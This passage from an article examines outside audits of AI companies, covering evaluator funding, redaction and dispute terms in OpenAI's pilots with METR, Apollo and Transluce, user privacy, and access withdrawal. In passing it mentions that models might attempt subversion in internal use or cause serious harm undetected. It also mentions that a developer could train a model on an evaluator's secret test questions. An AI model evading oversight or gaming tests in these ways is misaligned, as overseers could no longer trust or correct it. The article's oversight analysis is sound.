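Finding evidence against the claim can take much less reading. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 6,000 conversations would contain three or more bad replies only about 2% of the time. An evaluator who found three in such a sample, after 300 hours of reading, would have good reason to doubt the claim.

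The evaluator might also be unable to reach a conclusion. For example, if the company supplied only the last ten messages of each conversation, the evaluator couldn't tell how a user's attachment had developed. The evaluator should then report publicly that the claim remains untested and explain which data was missing.

The main weakness of this design is that the company may choose a claim that is true but unhelpful, such as one about the share of messages that show attachment instead of the share of users who show it. Evaluators should therefore negotiate the wording and spend part of their time looking for problems outside the agreed claims. METR's pilot leaves more room for this because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

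### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors may worry about losing business after an unfavourable report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it says the work is urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR reports that Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. If that business is significant, the partnership does not meet the Forum's first condition.

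METR and Transluce accept no payment for their work with OpenAI, although the company covers Transluce's computing costs. METR can afford this because donors fund it. In August, it announced around $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Evaluators funded by donations can still have conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Evaluators can exclude people with the closest ties, but a rule against any connection would leave very few qualified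 candidates.

Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom wants governments to license evaluators, because he fears that those who depend on AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence alone wouldn't prevent this if companies could still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator. A pooled fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to companies would deal with both problems.

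### Who may publish, and what happens in a dispute

After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

The November terms are better. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can also say if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

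Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee says that a manager ignored a warning and OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report the warning itself unless it has established it independently.

When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the same board committee. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less, though OpenAI still decides what access to grant.

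Apollo's dispute with OpenAI became public in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of withholding promised access and treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He said evaluators already had the company's largest training run, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff.

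Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is blocking Apollo or the two are still negotiating. The scope matters because training records can help show whether training rewarded subversion, but not whether models attempted it in internal use. If Meinke is right and the scope doesn't widen, Apollo can't properly test all four claims. Nightingale predicts Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

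### How to protect users' privacy

The Forum's fifth condition allows companies to withhold customers' sensitive data. This may matter little to an evaluator who studies a model's training, but users' conversations are the main evidence for one who studies emotional reliance.

An outside evaluator could work in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment for analysing data without taking it away. In MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens of the research institute AVERI describes this as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. For example, an evaluator could run a grader on the conversations and take away only the counts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too. If a developer saw an evaluator's secret test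 questions, it could train its model to answer them.

Counts alone aren't enough, because someone has to read conversations to check the grader. Users could donate their chats, as the 19 people in the study of delusional spirals did, but volunteers may differ greatly from other users. Or evaluators could read a random sample on the company's premises, with names and other identifying details removed. A company whose contractors already read users' chats, as Google's do, can't reasonably object to every outside reader. It should still tell its users who might read their messages.

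### Can a company withdraw access?

Companies can end or narrow voluntary access, and a small evaluator such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, has little power to stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Illinois will require independent compliance audits of the largest developers from 2028, but these audits are narrower than the access Altman promised.

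Access can also shrink without a formal withdrawal. Zvi notes that OpenAI presented its pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes the company will use the pilots as a step toward that pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

Until a law guarantees access, evaluators can at least discourage companies from withdrawing it. They can publish the terms before they start, sign contracts that last through several model updates, and keep the right to explain why they left. They also need funding that continues if a company ends their access.

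### Do outsiders look at everyday harms?

The November pilots mainly address loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. SecureBio's test of Astra concerned dangerous capabilities. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents with a company's internal agents, whether those agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI speeds up research. These questions are important, but they don't concern the people who regularly talk to chatbots.

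Transluce comes closest among the four, because the tests it will review include some for manipulation. But it will review how well OpenAI tests its models, not how users fare. Accenture's task at Anthropic is to check whether models behave in line with human values. That could include checking for flattery, though CNBC's account doesn't mention it.

The Forum's signatories want a wider scope. Their letter covers companies' deployment practices and significant incidents of real-world harm. It links to a mental health evaluation by Transluce as an early use of AEF-1. Outsiders have also studied everyday use through Anthropic's Insights pilot, though without reading any conversations.

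An embedded evaluator of emotional reliance could start with work that fits into six weeks, such as reading unflagged conversations and checking the grader. Studying how attachment develops would take longer. If the developer deletes old conversations, the evaluator can't reconstruct the past six months and would have to follow consenting users from the start, which would take longer than a four-month pilot.
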